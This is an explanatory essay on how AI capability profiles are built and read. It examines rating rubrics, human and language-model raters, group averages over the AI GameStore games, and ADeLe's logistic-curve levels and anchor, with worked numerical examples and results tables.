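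ADeLe's volume scale has a natural unit, time, which planning and memory lack. The project's web page, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, defines volume as proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs for the item. Except at the lower end, each level multiplies the time by ten. Level 5 starts at about 16 hours, so level 4 starts at a little over an hour and a half. Anyone who doubts a volume rating can check it by timing a competent person on the item.

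Prunty and colleagues treat each level as multiplying difficulty by a constant:

difficulty = e^(λ × level)

Prunty and colleagues set λ to 1, so each level is about 2.7 times as difficult as the one below, and level 4 is about 20 times as difficult as level 1. Level 0 means that an item does not require the capability, which is then left out of the calculation. The exponential form is convenient because dividing an agent's capability by an item's difficulty becomes subtraction on a logarithmic scale, which gives the margin. They wrote the rubrics expecting that most adults would meet a level-1 demand and only a small minority would meet a level-5 demand. But they do not claim that the levels correspond to fixed shares of the population, and their calculations do not depend on it.

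They also warn against comparing levels across capabilities. A 4 on working memory and a 4 on theory of mind are both high for their own capability, but they need not be equal in absolute terms. In the AI GameStore rubrics, level 4 for memory means keeping track of resources and enemies through a long strategy game, while level 4 for social reasoning means passing a test like Sally-Anne. Far more five-year-olds could pass the test than could manage the game. An agent at level 4 in memory and level 3 in social reasoning is therefore not necessarily better at memory than at social reasoning.

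Prunty and colleagues assume that all steps between levels are the same size, so that one more level of language lowers an agent's chances of success as much as one more level of object permanence. They have little choice, because one cannot tell from a single agent's results whether a scale is steeper or the agent is more capable. If the steps differ in size, the assumption introduces error into the capability estimates.

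Levels carry over even less well from one project to another. For example, recognising that someone hitting a coconut with a rock wants the food inside illustrates level 3 in AI GameStore's rubric for social reasoning, but level 1 in Prunty and colleagues' rubric for theory of mind.

### People as raters

In AI GameStore, three members of the research team rated each game independently and then discussed their differences until they agreed. This is a sensible method, but Ying and colleagues do not report how often the three agreed before the discussion. A game like Dark Cellar would get a single number for world-model learning, with no sign that it could have been rated differently. Members of the same team had also refined the games by playing them, so they knew the rules thoroughly. That helps with most ratings but makes world-model learning harder to judge, because the rater has to imagine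 not knowing the rules.

Rating by hand is feasible for 100 games and seven capabilities, but ADeLe has 16,108 items and 18 scales, which makes 289,944 ratings. At one minute each, the ratings would take one person about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

### Language models as raters

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the items. For each rating, the model receives the item and the rubric for one scale, which includes three examples for every level. It must reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5.

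To check the results, people rated 50 items on each scale, 900 ratings in all. They first worked separately and then reached a consensus by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their ratings over several rounds after seeing the others'. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and about 0 if their ratings are as spread out as random guesses. They also tried two other models as raters and had GPT-4o rate 200 multiple-choice questions again with the answer options in a different order.

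| Comparison | Average agreement | Lowest scale | Highest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with one another, before the consensus | 0.83 | 0.70 (social sciences) | 0.91 (three scales, including attention) |
| GPT-4o with the human consensus | 0.86 | 0.75 (applied sciences) | 0.94 (verbal expression; natural sciences) |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the human consensus | 0.83 | 0.67 (formal sciences) | 0.96 (natural sciences) |
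| Llama-3.1-8B with the human consensus | 0.74 | 0.54 (formal sciences) | 0.91 (logical reasoning) |
| GPT-4o before and after reordering the options | 0.92 | 0.74 (everyday knowledge) | 0.97 (volume) |

These figures are good but easy to overrate. By the usual formula for the index, two raters who always differ by exactly one level on a six-level scale would still score about 0.83, so an average of 0.86 is compatible with many one-level differences. It also does not show that GPT-4o rates better than a person, even though people agreed with one another at only 0.83, because the model's ratings were compared with a consensus. Discussion had already removed much of the individual error from that consensus.

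The reordering test gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement is noise. Moving the right answer from B to D should not change what a question demands, and for most scales it hardly changed the ratings. The exception is everyday knowledge, where the agreement between GPT-4o's two sets of ratings was only 0.74.

Some of the larger disagreements between GPT-4o and human raters concern the boundary between two scales. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters put the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o put it at 4. This is probably because the human raters classed the question as biology, which is a natural science, while GPT-4o classed it as medicine, which ADeLe counts as an applied science. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that either misjudged how hard the question is. GPT-4o gave the higher rating in all the disagreements of this kind that Zhou and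 colleagues print.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well each rater's ratings predict which items a model will answer correctly, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On items similar to those used to build the predictor, the ratings from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both reached 0.84, and those from Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.80. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does not depend on a particular rater. But Llama's ratings agreed much less with the human consensus and still predicted almost as well, so good predictions are weak evidence that the ratings measure what the rubrics describe. For example, a rater could consistently confuse two kinds of knowledge and still give high ratings to the items that models get wrong.

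### Two models that disagree

Prunty and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate how much every item demands each of their 18 capabilities. They compared the two sets of ratings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models put the items in the same order of demand and 0 if the orders are unrelated. This is a stricter test than checking whether the ratings are close, because two raters who give nearly every item a 1 or a 2 will be close on nearly every item even if they order the items differently.

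Prunty and colleagues dropped two capabilities: attention and inhibitory control (correlation 0.09), and prospective memory (−0.03). The correlations for the other 16 ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

| Capability | Rank correlation | Average difference in levels | Items rated within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.81 | 0.45 | 88% |
| Spatial reasoning and navigation | 0.72 | 0.53 | 89% |
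| Planning | 0.53 | 0.51 | 89% |
| Episodic memory | 0.50 | 0.53 | 87% |
| Semantic memory | 0.47 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Working memory | 0.39 | 0.93 | 77% |
| Mental simulation | 0.38 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Attention and inhibitory control (dropped) | 0.09 | 0.87 | 79% |
| Prospective memory (dropped) | −0.03 | 0.66 | 82% |

The rank correlations between the two models' ratings are low for working memory and mental simulation. For working memory, the ratings also differed by almost a whole level on average, which is large for a set of items that mostly sit between levels 1 and 3. Prunty and colleagues conclude that most disagreements were small because, even where the correlation was low, the models were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. The rank correlations are the better guide, because the two capabilities they dropped do just as well on the within-one-level measure. For prospective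 memory, the models were within one level on 82% of items, although their ratings were uncorrelated.

The pattern makes some sense. If a story is about what one character believes about another, a rater can see from the text that it demands theory of mind. The demand for working memory is harder to see in a question's text, so a rater has to imagine someone solving it. Prospective memory means remembering a plan for later, and it is hard to see how a text question that a model answers at once could require that. The disagreement may therefore come from the items as much as from the raters.

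For the capabilities they kept, Prunty and colleagues averaged the two models' ratings. Some of the differences between the ratings were systematic. For example, GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini 3 Flash for semantic memory. Averaging offsets errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove errors that both models share.

### The circularity objection

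Using language models to rate the items on which researchers then test language models may seem circular. A model might rate an item as demanding simply because it tends to fail the item itself. We would then expect similar models to fail the item too, and we would learn little from the rating about planning or memory.

Prunty and colleagues raise this objection and reply that rating a task is separate from solving it. The rater only applies a rubric, as an examiner can apply a marking scheme without sitting the exam. People wrote the rubrics, so the standard comes from human judgement. Other studies have found that models apply such rubrics much as human experts do.

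The reply is reasonable, but the roles overlap in practice. GPT-4o rated the ADeLe items and is also one of the 15 models Zhou and colleagues profiled. Gemini 3 Flash rated the workplace items and is one of the six systems in that study. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's ratings depart from the human consensus on the same items that it gets wrong, which would be the most direct sign of a problem. The correlation, averaged over the 18 scales, was practically zero (−0.06).

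The correlation varied considerably around this average, however. It was 0.38 for applied sciences, 0.29 for social sciences, 0.27 for natural sciences and −0.35 for attention. With only 50 items per scale, some values of this size could arise by chance. But the positive ones all concern knowledge, where one would expect a problem. A model that doesn't know the answer to a medical question may also not know whether a first-year student or only a specialist could answer it.

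The human check also covers only some of the rubrics. People rated a sample of the ADeLe items with the ADeLe rubrics, none of which is for planning or episodic memory. For their own 18 rubrics, Prunty and colleagues report how well two models agree with each other, but rely on earlier studies for agreement with people. Two models trained on much the same text may make the same errors in rating what makes a task hard, which their agreement would not reveal.

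Human raters can misjudge difficulty, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that the ratings are correct. The best evidence is how people perform on the items. If questions demand increasing amounts of one capability and are otherwise alike, fewer people should answer the more demanding ones correctly. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* combines ADeLe ratings with international success rates for 183 questions from the version of TIMSS, a school mathematics and science test, given to 13- and 14-year-olds. It uses these data to place students on the ADeLe scales, which assumes the ratings are correct, but the same data could also test the ratings. Prunty and colleagues also leave the comparison with human performance to future work. Even a scale that holds for people might not hold for machines.

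## Averaging scores over tasks that share a capability

The simplest way to turn rated items into a profile is to average scores. To score an agent's memory, an evaluator takes the agent's mean score on all the items that demand memory, then does the same for planning, language and other capabilities. The calculation needs no statistical model, and anyone can check it with a spreadsheet.

If the items have demand levels, the evaluator also has to choose a threshold. A memory group with a threshold of 1 contains every item that demands any memory, while a threshold of 3 keeps only those at level 3 or above. If the average falls as the threshold rises, the agent may be reaching the limits of its memory, but the items that demand more memory may also demand more of other capabilities.

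Researchers averaged scores within groups of tasks before they had demand levels. In 2019, Osband and colleagues released bsuite, a set of small experiments for reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. They tagged each experiment with what it tests, such as memory or exploration, and averaged the scores under each tag. In one memory experiment, the agent sees a cue, waits a number of steps and then has to act on the cue. The agent can fail for few reasons other than forgetting the cue, so the tag is fairly trustworthy.

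AgentBoard (Ma et al., 2024) similarly breaks down language-model agents' results into scores for memory, planning, world modelling and three other skills. It uses nine kinds of task, most of them from earlier benchmarks, including household chores in a text world and shopping on a simulated website. The tasks' designers did not try to isolate single capabilities, so a planning score also reflects the other skills the tasks require.

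### Tags on whole benchmarks

Evaluators often save work by tagging whole benchmarks by capability. They might file three mathematics tests under "reasoning" and report the average as the model's reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues object that many radar plots in AI evaluations, including some labelled "capability", show only averages of this kind. They count a score as a measure of a capability only if the evaluation accounts for what the items demand or how difficult they are.

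A check of 14 benchmarks shows how far off the tags can be. For each benchmark, the ADeLe Team compared the capabilities that its designers claimed to measure with the capabilities that it measures according to the demand ratings of its items. They then gave it a validity score. They do not spell out the formula in their post, but this one reproduces every score above zero:

validity = capabilities both claimed and measured / all capabilities claimed, measured or both

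Suppose a benchmark's designers claim that it tests logical reasoning and critical thinking, but the ratings show that it tests logical reasoning and everyday knowledge. One of these three capabilities is both claimed and measured, so the validity score is 33%.

The science benchmark SciBench scored highest in the check, at 40%, which is consistent with matches on two of five capabilities. Omni-Math scored 33%, ChemLLMBench 25%, and MMLU-Pro and MATH 17% each. The other nine scored 0%, including the SAT and LSAT admission tests and a benchmark called "Reasoning".

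The score is harsh, since a benchmark that measures the one capability its designers claim but also demands two others gets at most 33%. It also counts all capabilities equally, so a minor extra demand lowers the score as much as a major one. A score of 0% is a more serious problem, because it means the benchmark measures none of the capabilities its designers claim. The chart lists only reasoning and everyday knowledge for TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, and neither is both claimed and measured. Presumably the designers claimed reasoning and the questions mostly test knowledge. If so, averaging TimeQA into a "reasoning" group would lower the reasoning score of any model that knows little history.

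### One hundred games from the app charts

AI GameStore rates each game separately instead of tagging whole benchmarks. Ying and colleagues started with the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories in each of 15 countries, and added the top 500 independent games on the computer game store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged whether each game would work as a test. People had to be able to play it within a few minutes and without the special knowledge that a game like poker requires. It also needed a numerical score and rules that a short program could reproduce. This left 100 games.

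Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote a new version of each game from a description. After automated tests for bugs, members of the research team played the drafts and asked for changes in plain language, averaging 4.7 rounds per game. All the games are played with only the keyboard and have several levels of increasing difficulty.

The adapted games seem to require similar mental abilities to the originals. Ying and colleagues had 25 people play adapted games and then watch one clip from the original and one from an unrelated game. The players rated how well the required mental abilities matched on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the original 81 and the unrelated game 30.

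The filter probably helps to explain why the games demand so little memory, since it excludes any game that takes hours to unfold.

For comparison, 106 people each played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes per game. That makes 1,060 episodes, so the human result for a typical game comes from ten or eleven players. Participants could restart a game within the two minutes but never returned to it later.

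The seven models played each game three times for two minutes of game time. They were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta and Qwen3-VL-32B from Alibaba. The harness paused the game after every second of play, and the models could restart a game at any time.

Models therefore had more time than people to choose their actions, although game time was equal. A person had to choose while the game was running, but a model could use each of the 120 pauses. Many models took at least 20 minutes to finish an episode that lasted two minutes for a person.

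### From points to a percentage of human play

A hundred points may be a triumph in one game and a poor start in another, so Ying and colleagues divide each model's points by the median human score for that game:

relative score = 100 × model's points / median human points

If the median player gets 400 points and a model gets 60, its relative score is 15. Any score below 1 then becomes 1, and any score above 10,000 becomes 10,000.

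The combined score for the games is their geometric mean, found by multiplying the *n* scores together and taking the *n*th root. This keeps a few very high scores from dominating the result. For example, a model that does badly on three games, scoring 10 on each, but scores 5,000 on a fourth has an ordinary mean of about 1,258 and a geometric mean of about 47.

The scores need a minimum because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. But the choice of 1 is arbitrary, and it affects the results considerably because the models scored below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games. If they got no points on those games, lowering the minimum from 1 to 0.1 would reduce the best model's overall score from about 8 to between 3 and 4.

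The overall score is also not close to a model's score on most individual games. A model that scores the minimum on 30–40% of games and averages 8 overall must average between 20 and 34 on the others. It makes almost no progress on some games and reaches perhaps a quarter of the human score on others, and the models beat the median player on a handful of easy games.

A low relative score can also reflect good human play, because the same number of points earns a model a lower percentage on games that people find easy. A low group average for memory therefore means that the model did badly compared with people on games that demand memory. This comparison is useful, but it does not measure the model's memory on an absolute scale.

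### What the seven models scored

The table gives the geometric means over all 100 games. A score of 100 would match the median human player.

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 | 5.9–11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 | 5.5–10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.4–10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 | 5.1–9.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 4.4–8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 | 4.3–7.8 |
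| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.7 | 3.4–6.4 |

Another table in the paper, also described as covering all 100 games, ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 9.0, but that is its score on the ten public games. The order of the leading models matters little, since the differences among the top six are not statistically significant.

Ying and colleagues then grouped the games by capability at three demand thresholds. The models scored lowest on average in the memory, planning and world-model learning groups. The averages for planning and social reasoning also fell significantly as the threshold rose. Ying and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models have trouble with keeping information over time, even with a scratchpad, and with games whose rules they have to work out.

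The November 2026 revision of the paper adds a second grouping, which assigns each game to the capability it demands most. The scores below are for the seven models together.

| Highest demand | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
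| No single highest demand | 29 | 4.7 |

This grouping puts each game in only one row, which makes the rows easier to compare. Planning and world-model learning again score low, but the planning score now averages four games and the world-model learning score three. Memory has no row because it is not the single highest demand of any game. The finding that models are weak at memory therefore depends entirely on games that demand at least as much of another capability.

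The groups in the original analysis also differ greatly in size. The average demand for visual processing is 2.23 and varies little, so more than 90 of the 100 games must demand some of it. At a low threshold, the average score for the visual processing group is therefore nearly the same as the overall score.

### Games that demand several capabilities

The models' scores also fell sharply as games demanded more capabilities. The models came close to the median human mostly on games with a high demand for just one. Ying and colleagues conclude that success requires being able to combine capabilities as well as being competent in each.

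Scores can fall as a game demands more capabilities even if integrating them adds no difficulty. Suppose a model meets each demand 80% of the time, independently of the others, and must meet all of them to make progress. It would succeed 80% of the time with one demand, 64% with two and 51% with three. To show that integration is a separate problem, one would have to find that the model's scores fall faster than its success rates on the individual demands predict.

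### Are the models just too slow?

The harness gives a model one decision per second, so it can't react to anything that happens in between. This limit could cause low scores in action games even if the model's memory and planning are sound. To check this, Ying and colleagues looked only at games rated 2 or lower for spatial-temporal coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games. Scores there ranged from 5.9 to 8.2, compared with 4.7 to 8.3 on the full set, so the best models did no better when timing mattered little.

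This is good evidence that slow reactions are not the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence that they hardly matter, because puzzles and strategy games probably demand more planning than action games do. If the models are weak at planning, the extra planning could lower their scores as much as the slower pace raises them. A cleaner comparison would test the models on the same game at two speeds.

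### Later models

All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The November revision includes one later run of Claude Opus 4.6 on the ten public games with the Claude Code harness. Opus 4.6 scored 12.5, while Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9 on the same games with the standard harness. Opus 4.6 also used about 60% more tokens per game.

Ying and colleagues present this as a sign that a better harness can change the score substantially. They may well be right, but the run changed both the model and the harness, so their effects can't be separated. Ten games are also too few for a precise comparison. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the public games runs from 2.1 to 16.9, which includes the newer agent's score. The revision gives no group averages for this run, so we can't tell whether memory, planning and world-model learning improved along with the total.

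In a newer benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, AI systems repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence that they learn from experience. AI GameStore cannot test this kind of learning because every game ends after a single two-minute episode. Epoch AI's result fits the low scores for world-model learning, but it comes from one board game, and getting better with practice takes more than discovering hidden rules.

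### A low memory score without a weak memory

A more basic problem with group averages than small samples is that an item that demands two capabilities belongs to two groups, so a weakness in one capability lowers the average for the other.

Suppose an agent has an excellent memory but plans badly. It scores 80 on every game that does not demand planning and 10 on every game that does, whether or not the game demands memory. The benchmark contains three games that demand memory, and two of them also demand planning. The agent's scores on the three games are 80, 10 and 10, so its group average for memory is:

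(80 × 10 × 10)^(1/3) = 20

The ordinary mean would be a little higher, at 33. Both calculations make the agent's memory look poor, although it lost no points because of memory. Running it a hundred more times on the same three games would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

The evaluator could discover the mistake by sorting the games by both demands at once:

| | No planning demand | Planning demand |
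|---|---|---|
| No memory demand | 80 | 10 |
| Memory demand | 80 | 10 |

Within either column, the agent scores the same whether or not the games demand memory. Within either row, it scores 70 points lower on the games that demand planning. This comparison works only if the benchmark has games in all four cells. If every memory game also demanded planning, the lower left cell would be empty, and the scores would be consistent with either weak or sound memory.

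Group averages can also hide a weakness. An agent with poor memory might score 40 instead of 80 on any game that requires memory. Suppose it also has poor vision and scores 10 on games with cluttered screens. If the memory games have simple screens, its memory average is 40, well above its overall average on a benchmark full of cluttered games. An evaluator who looked for the lowest group average would have the developers work on vision and ignore the memory problem.

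Something like the first case may have happened in AI GameStore. Water Sort, the water-pouring puzzle, demands planning, so a low score on the adapted version would lower a model's planning average. But Ying and colleagues saw GPT-5.2 repeatedly break the rules of that version by trying to pour water onto a different colour. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. The model also sometimes described a half-full tube as empty.

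The first mistake looks like a failure to learn a rule from experience, and the second like a failure of vision, so neither is obviously a failure of planning. GPT-5.2 may also plan badly, but a player that does not know which moves are legal or which tubes are empty will lose however well it plans. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail a game because of a capability other than the one with the highest demand, and they call the averages in their second grouping "descriptive".

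### How many games demand memory?

With whole-number ratings averaging 0.20, at most 20 of the 100 games can demand any memory, and at most six can demand level 3 or above. The standard deviation of 0.72 narrows these ranges further. Between eight and eleven games must demand memory, with two to six of them at level 3 or above.

In a group this small, a single game has a large effect. Suppose a model's score on one game drops from 80 to the minimum of 1, perhaps because it misunderstands the controls. This lowers the geometric mean by about 4% over 100 games, but by about 42% over eight. The confidence intervals reflect some of this uncertainty, but they can't reflect the possibility that all eight games share some other demand.

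Errors in the ratings matter more in small groups too. If the raters disagree about whether two games demand any memory, their decision could change the size of an eight-game group by a quarter. The November revision of the paper reports how far the three raters agreed before they discussed their ratings, which the February version did not. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, they reached 0.81 for all ratings together and between 0.56 and 0.84 for single capabilities.

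The ten public games offer a rough test of whether planning and memory demands lower the models' scores as much as the group averages suggest. Their average planning demand is 2.20, compared with 0.95 for the full set, and their average memory demand is 0.60, compared with 0.20. Ying and colleagues nevertheless describe the public games as representative, and people found them about as hard and as much fun as the full set. If planning and memory were the main obstacle for the models, they should score much lower on the public games. Six of the seven models did score lower, but the average drop across all seven was only about a fifth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher. The drop is smaller than expected, but ten games are too few to be conclusive, and the public games may be easier in other ways.

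### Comparison with other benchmarks

In the November revision, Ying and colleagues also checked the group averages against established benchmarks. For each capability except spatial-temporal coordination, they compared the seven models' ranking by group average with their ranking on a benchmark that tests a similar ability. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was highest for physical reasoning, at 0.90. It was 0.82 for planning, 0.70 for memory and 0.66 for world-model learning.

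With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the correlations for memory and world-model learning fall short of that. The benchmarks for these two capabilities are also imperfect matches. BABILong, the memory benchmark, asks about facts scattered through a very long text that stays in the model's prompt the whole time. ARC-AGI-1, the world-model learning benchmark, presents visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples rather than by acting.

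A more serious difficulty is that strong models tend to do well on everything. The overall ranking in AI GameStore correlates at 0.94 with a general index of model performance, so a model that ranks high for planning could rank high on a planning benchmark simply because it is a better model. If the planning average measures planning in particular, it should agree better with planning benchmarks than with memory or vision benchmarks. Ying and colleagues do not report that comparison.

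### Separating the demands statistically

Regression is a standard way to deal with overlapping demands. It estimates how much each demand lowers the score while holding the others constant, which extends the comparison in the four-cell table from two capabilities to seven. Ying and colleagues regressed the scores on the full demand profiles but did not get robust results. They attribute this to having only 100 games, with too few that demand some of the capabilities.

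Adding more games of the same kind would help only slowly. About one game in ten now demands memory, so it would take about a thousand games to get a hundred that do, and many of the hundred might also demand planning. Ying and colleagues therefore want to look for games with rare combinations of demands. For memory, the most useful additions would be games that demand a lot of it and little else.

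## Reading a capability level from a curve of success against demand

Items that demand a lot of one capability and little of anything else are also rare among ADeLe's 16,108 items. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues measure each capability using items on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that capability. Using only "pure" items, which make no demand on any other scale, would discard most of the battery. Measuring a model's success rate at every combination of demand levels would require at least 6^19 items, or about 600 trillion, because there are six levels on each of 19 dimensions (the 18 scales plus unguessability).

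### Choosing the items

To measure a model at level *l* of a capability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items that demand exactly *l* of that capability and at most *l* of any other. They call these items a "dominant" slice. In their example for level 2 of identifying relevant information, all three candidate items have a 2 on that scale.

| Item | Highest demand on any other scale | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
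| A question about a population | 1 | Yes |
| A question about a Baron Todd | 3 (attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality) | No |
| A medical question about a 58-year-old man | 5 (applied sciences) | No |

A model that gets the medical question wrong probably lacks medical knowledge, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it can pick out relevant information. The question is still useful in the level 5 slice for applied sciences.

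The rule allows ties, so an item with a 4 on five scales counts towards all five. Ties are common. The item counts on Zhou and colleagues' 18 curves add up to about 50,600, so the average item appears in about three slices. The slices reduce the overlap that distorts group averages, but much of it remains.

### From success rates to a level

Each slice gives a success rate for every level from 1 to 5 that has items. The slice for natural-science knowledge has 57 items at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4, 699 at level 5 and none at level 1. Zhou and colleagues fit the usual logistic curve to these rates by adjusting its slope and its midpoint, the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Every level with at least 100 items has the same weight in the fit, so the 2,366 items at level 4 count no more in total than the 663 at level 3. Levels with fewer than 100 items get proportionally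 less weight.

Zhou and colleagues also add an invented data point, an "anchor", which assumes that every model has a success rate of zero at level 20. The anchor has as much weight as all the real results combined. It ensures that the curve eventually falls, even for a model that does about equally well at all five levels.

The model's level is the area under the curve from zero demand onwards. For a high jumper who clears everything up to two metres and nothing above, the curve is a rectangle with a height of 1 and a width of 2, so the area is 2, which matches the height the jumper can clear. A smooth curve falls below 100% before the midpoint but stays above zero after it. These two differences nearly cancel out, so the area is close to the midpoint. With a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 4, for example, the area is 4.02.

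The area and the midpoint differ more for weak models. If a model fails half of even the easiest items, its midpoint is 0, but with a slope of 1 its area is 0.69. A still weaker model could have a negative midpoint, which would make no sense as an amount of ability, but its area can't be negative. On the project's web page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence uses the midpoint as the level. The two definitions are interchangeable for most purposes.

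Either way, a model at level 4 fails about half of the level-4 items in the slice, whereas people usually take a student's having "reached level 4" to mean something closer to mastery. A company that needs a 90% success rate has to give the model easier work, and how much easier depends on the slope. With a slope of 2, a model at level 4 succeeds 90% of the time at a demand of about 2.9. With a slope of 1, it does so at a demand of 1.8, and with a slope of 0.5 it never reaches 90%. A profile that lists only levels would not distinguish these three models.

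The slope also shows how well a single demand predicts success. Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and for calibrating knowns and unknowns, with midpoints around levels 3 to 4 and little variation between models. The curves for knowledge of social sciences were much flatter, possibly because a history question can require only a school-level education and still depend on a fact the model never learned.

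### Fifteen models from before the spring of 2025

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models from three families. The table shows each model's average success rate on the whole battery. Numbers with a "B" give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

| Group | Share of items correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, base models | Babbage-002 10.2%; Davinci-002 15.7% |
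| OpenAI, chat models | GPT-3.5 Turbo 41.4%; GPT-4o 71.3% |
| OpenAI, reasoning models | o1-mini 77.0%; o1 84.3% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 1B 21.6%; 3B 37.8%; 11B 46.3%; 90B 64.5%; 405B 68.3% |
| DeepSeek, R1 distillations | 1.5B 35.3%; 7B 55.5%; 14B 69.8%; 32B 74.8% |

Base models are trained only to continue text, while chat models are also trained to follow instructions. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training small existing models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1.

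The 32B distillation has a higher average than Llama 405B, a model more than ten times its size. The profiles help explain this. Knowledge levels depend mainly on model size and are lower in small and distilled models. Reasoning training raises the levels for logical and quantitative reasoning, even in small models. A user who needs obscure facts might therefore be better off with the larger model, despite its lower average.

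Reasoning models also did better at identifying relevant information and at understanding other minds. On both scales the other models levelled off at around 4, while some reasoning models got past 5. The result for understanding other minds surprised Zhou and colleagues, who warn that it comes from only about 300 items.

Some items may also test something other than the capability they are rated for. Both GPT-4o and the human raters put one item at level 5 for understanding other minds. It is about a celebrity who has to decide whether to deny some gossip. The model has to pick which of four conclusions must be true if the passage is true, which tests logic at least as much as social understanding. If many of the 300 items are like this one, training in reasoning could raise a model's social level without making it any better at understanding people.

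In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, levels rose with size, but the largest model improved little on the second-largest on nearly every scale. Zhou and colleagues consider this more informative than a similar flattening of benchmark averages. Levels have no upper limit, but an average can't exceed 100%, and mislabelled questions may cap it lower, so it has to flatten as models improve. The evidence is thin because it comes from one step in each of two families. Llama 405B also belongs to a slightly earlier release than the smaller Llama models, so size was not the only difference.

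Comparing a model's levels with one another is harder than comparing models on one scale. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that nobody had calibrated the ADeLe scales against the human population, either singly or in relation to each other. They propose to define an item's level by the share *p* of the world's people who would get it right:

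level = −log_B(p)

The base *B* can differ from scale to scale. If one person in 100 can answer an item, its level is 2 with a base of 10 but 3.3 with a base of 4, so the same number on two uncalibrated scales can mean very different degrees of rarity. After recalibrating the scales, Romero and colleagues find that AI models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other capabilities. However, they had no worldwide test results, so they used a language model to estimate the world population's performance from the results of particular groups, such as schoolchildren.

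### Newer models and levels above 5

All 15 models are now old, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful ones have appeared since. Microsoft says that GPT-5, like o1, shows clear gains in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want.

The post *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses a larger collection of 21 profiles, none for Anthropic's Claude models. It combines the 18 scales into ten groups and, for each group, tracks the models that had the highest level when they came out. Their levels have risen in a nearly straight line over time in every group except attention, and the best have passed level 5 in all ten groups.

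The battery has no items above level 5, so no model has been observed failing half the items at level 7. A level of 7 is an extrapolation from how rarely the model fails easier items. According to the post, this makes the estimates for the strongest models less robust. The anchor makes the problem worse, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model answers 90% of items correctly at level 1, 89% at level 2, and so on down to 86% at level 5. A logistic curve fitted to these five rates alone would fall to 50% at about level 24. With the anchor at level 20 and equal weights for the five rates, a least-squares fit gives a level of about 9. For the same answers, moving the anchor to level 15 lowers the result to about 8, and moving it to level 30 raises it to about 12.

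On the volume scale, where each level multiplies the time a person would need by ten, levels 8 and 12 differ by a factor of 10,000. Zhou and colleagues defend the anchor by saying that zero success at level 20 is plausible given what the levels mean. This is true for volume, since a level-20 item would take a competent person more than a trillion years. But zero success would be just as plausible at level 30, and the definitions of the levels give no reason to choose one over the other.

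The anchor matters much less for a model that starts to fail within the rated range. If its curve has a midpoint of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the predicted success rate at level 20 is practically zero, so the anchor hardly changes the fit. The level of 4.3 for Llama 405B in natural-science knowledge is therefore more trustworthy than any level of 8 or 9.

The anchor also compresses differences between the strongest models. A second invented model that scores between 94% and 96% at every level makes fewer than half as many errors as the first, but its level would be only about 10. The order of the strongest models may well be right, but the distances between them depend heavily on the anchor, as do the straight trend lines past level 5. To solve this, evaluators would need items hard enough to make the best models fail, not just more items like those in the battery.

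### How much do language models reason?

Researchers have published confident claims both that language models can reason and that they cannot, often citing benchmark scores as evidence. Zhou and colleagues rated the items of 12 benchmarks that feature in this debate, and six of the benchmarks show the pattern.

| Benchmark | Typical level of reasoning demands | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|
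| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | 1 | Few |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Low | Few |
| MATH500 (competition-style problems) | 2–3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 3 | Specialist knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied puzzles) | 3–4 | Long and unusual items |
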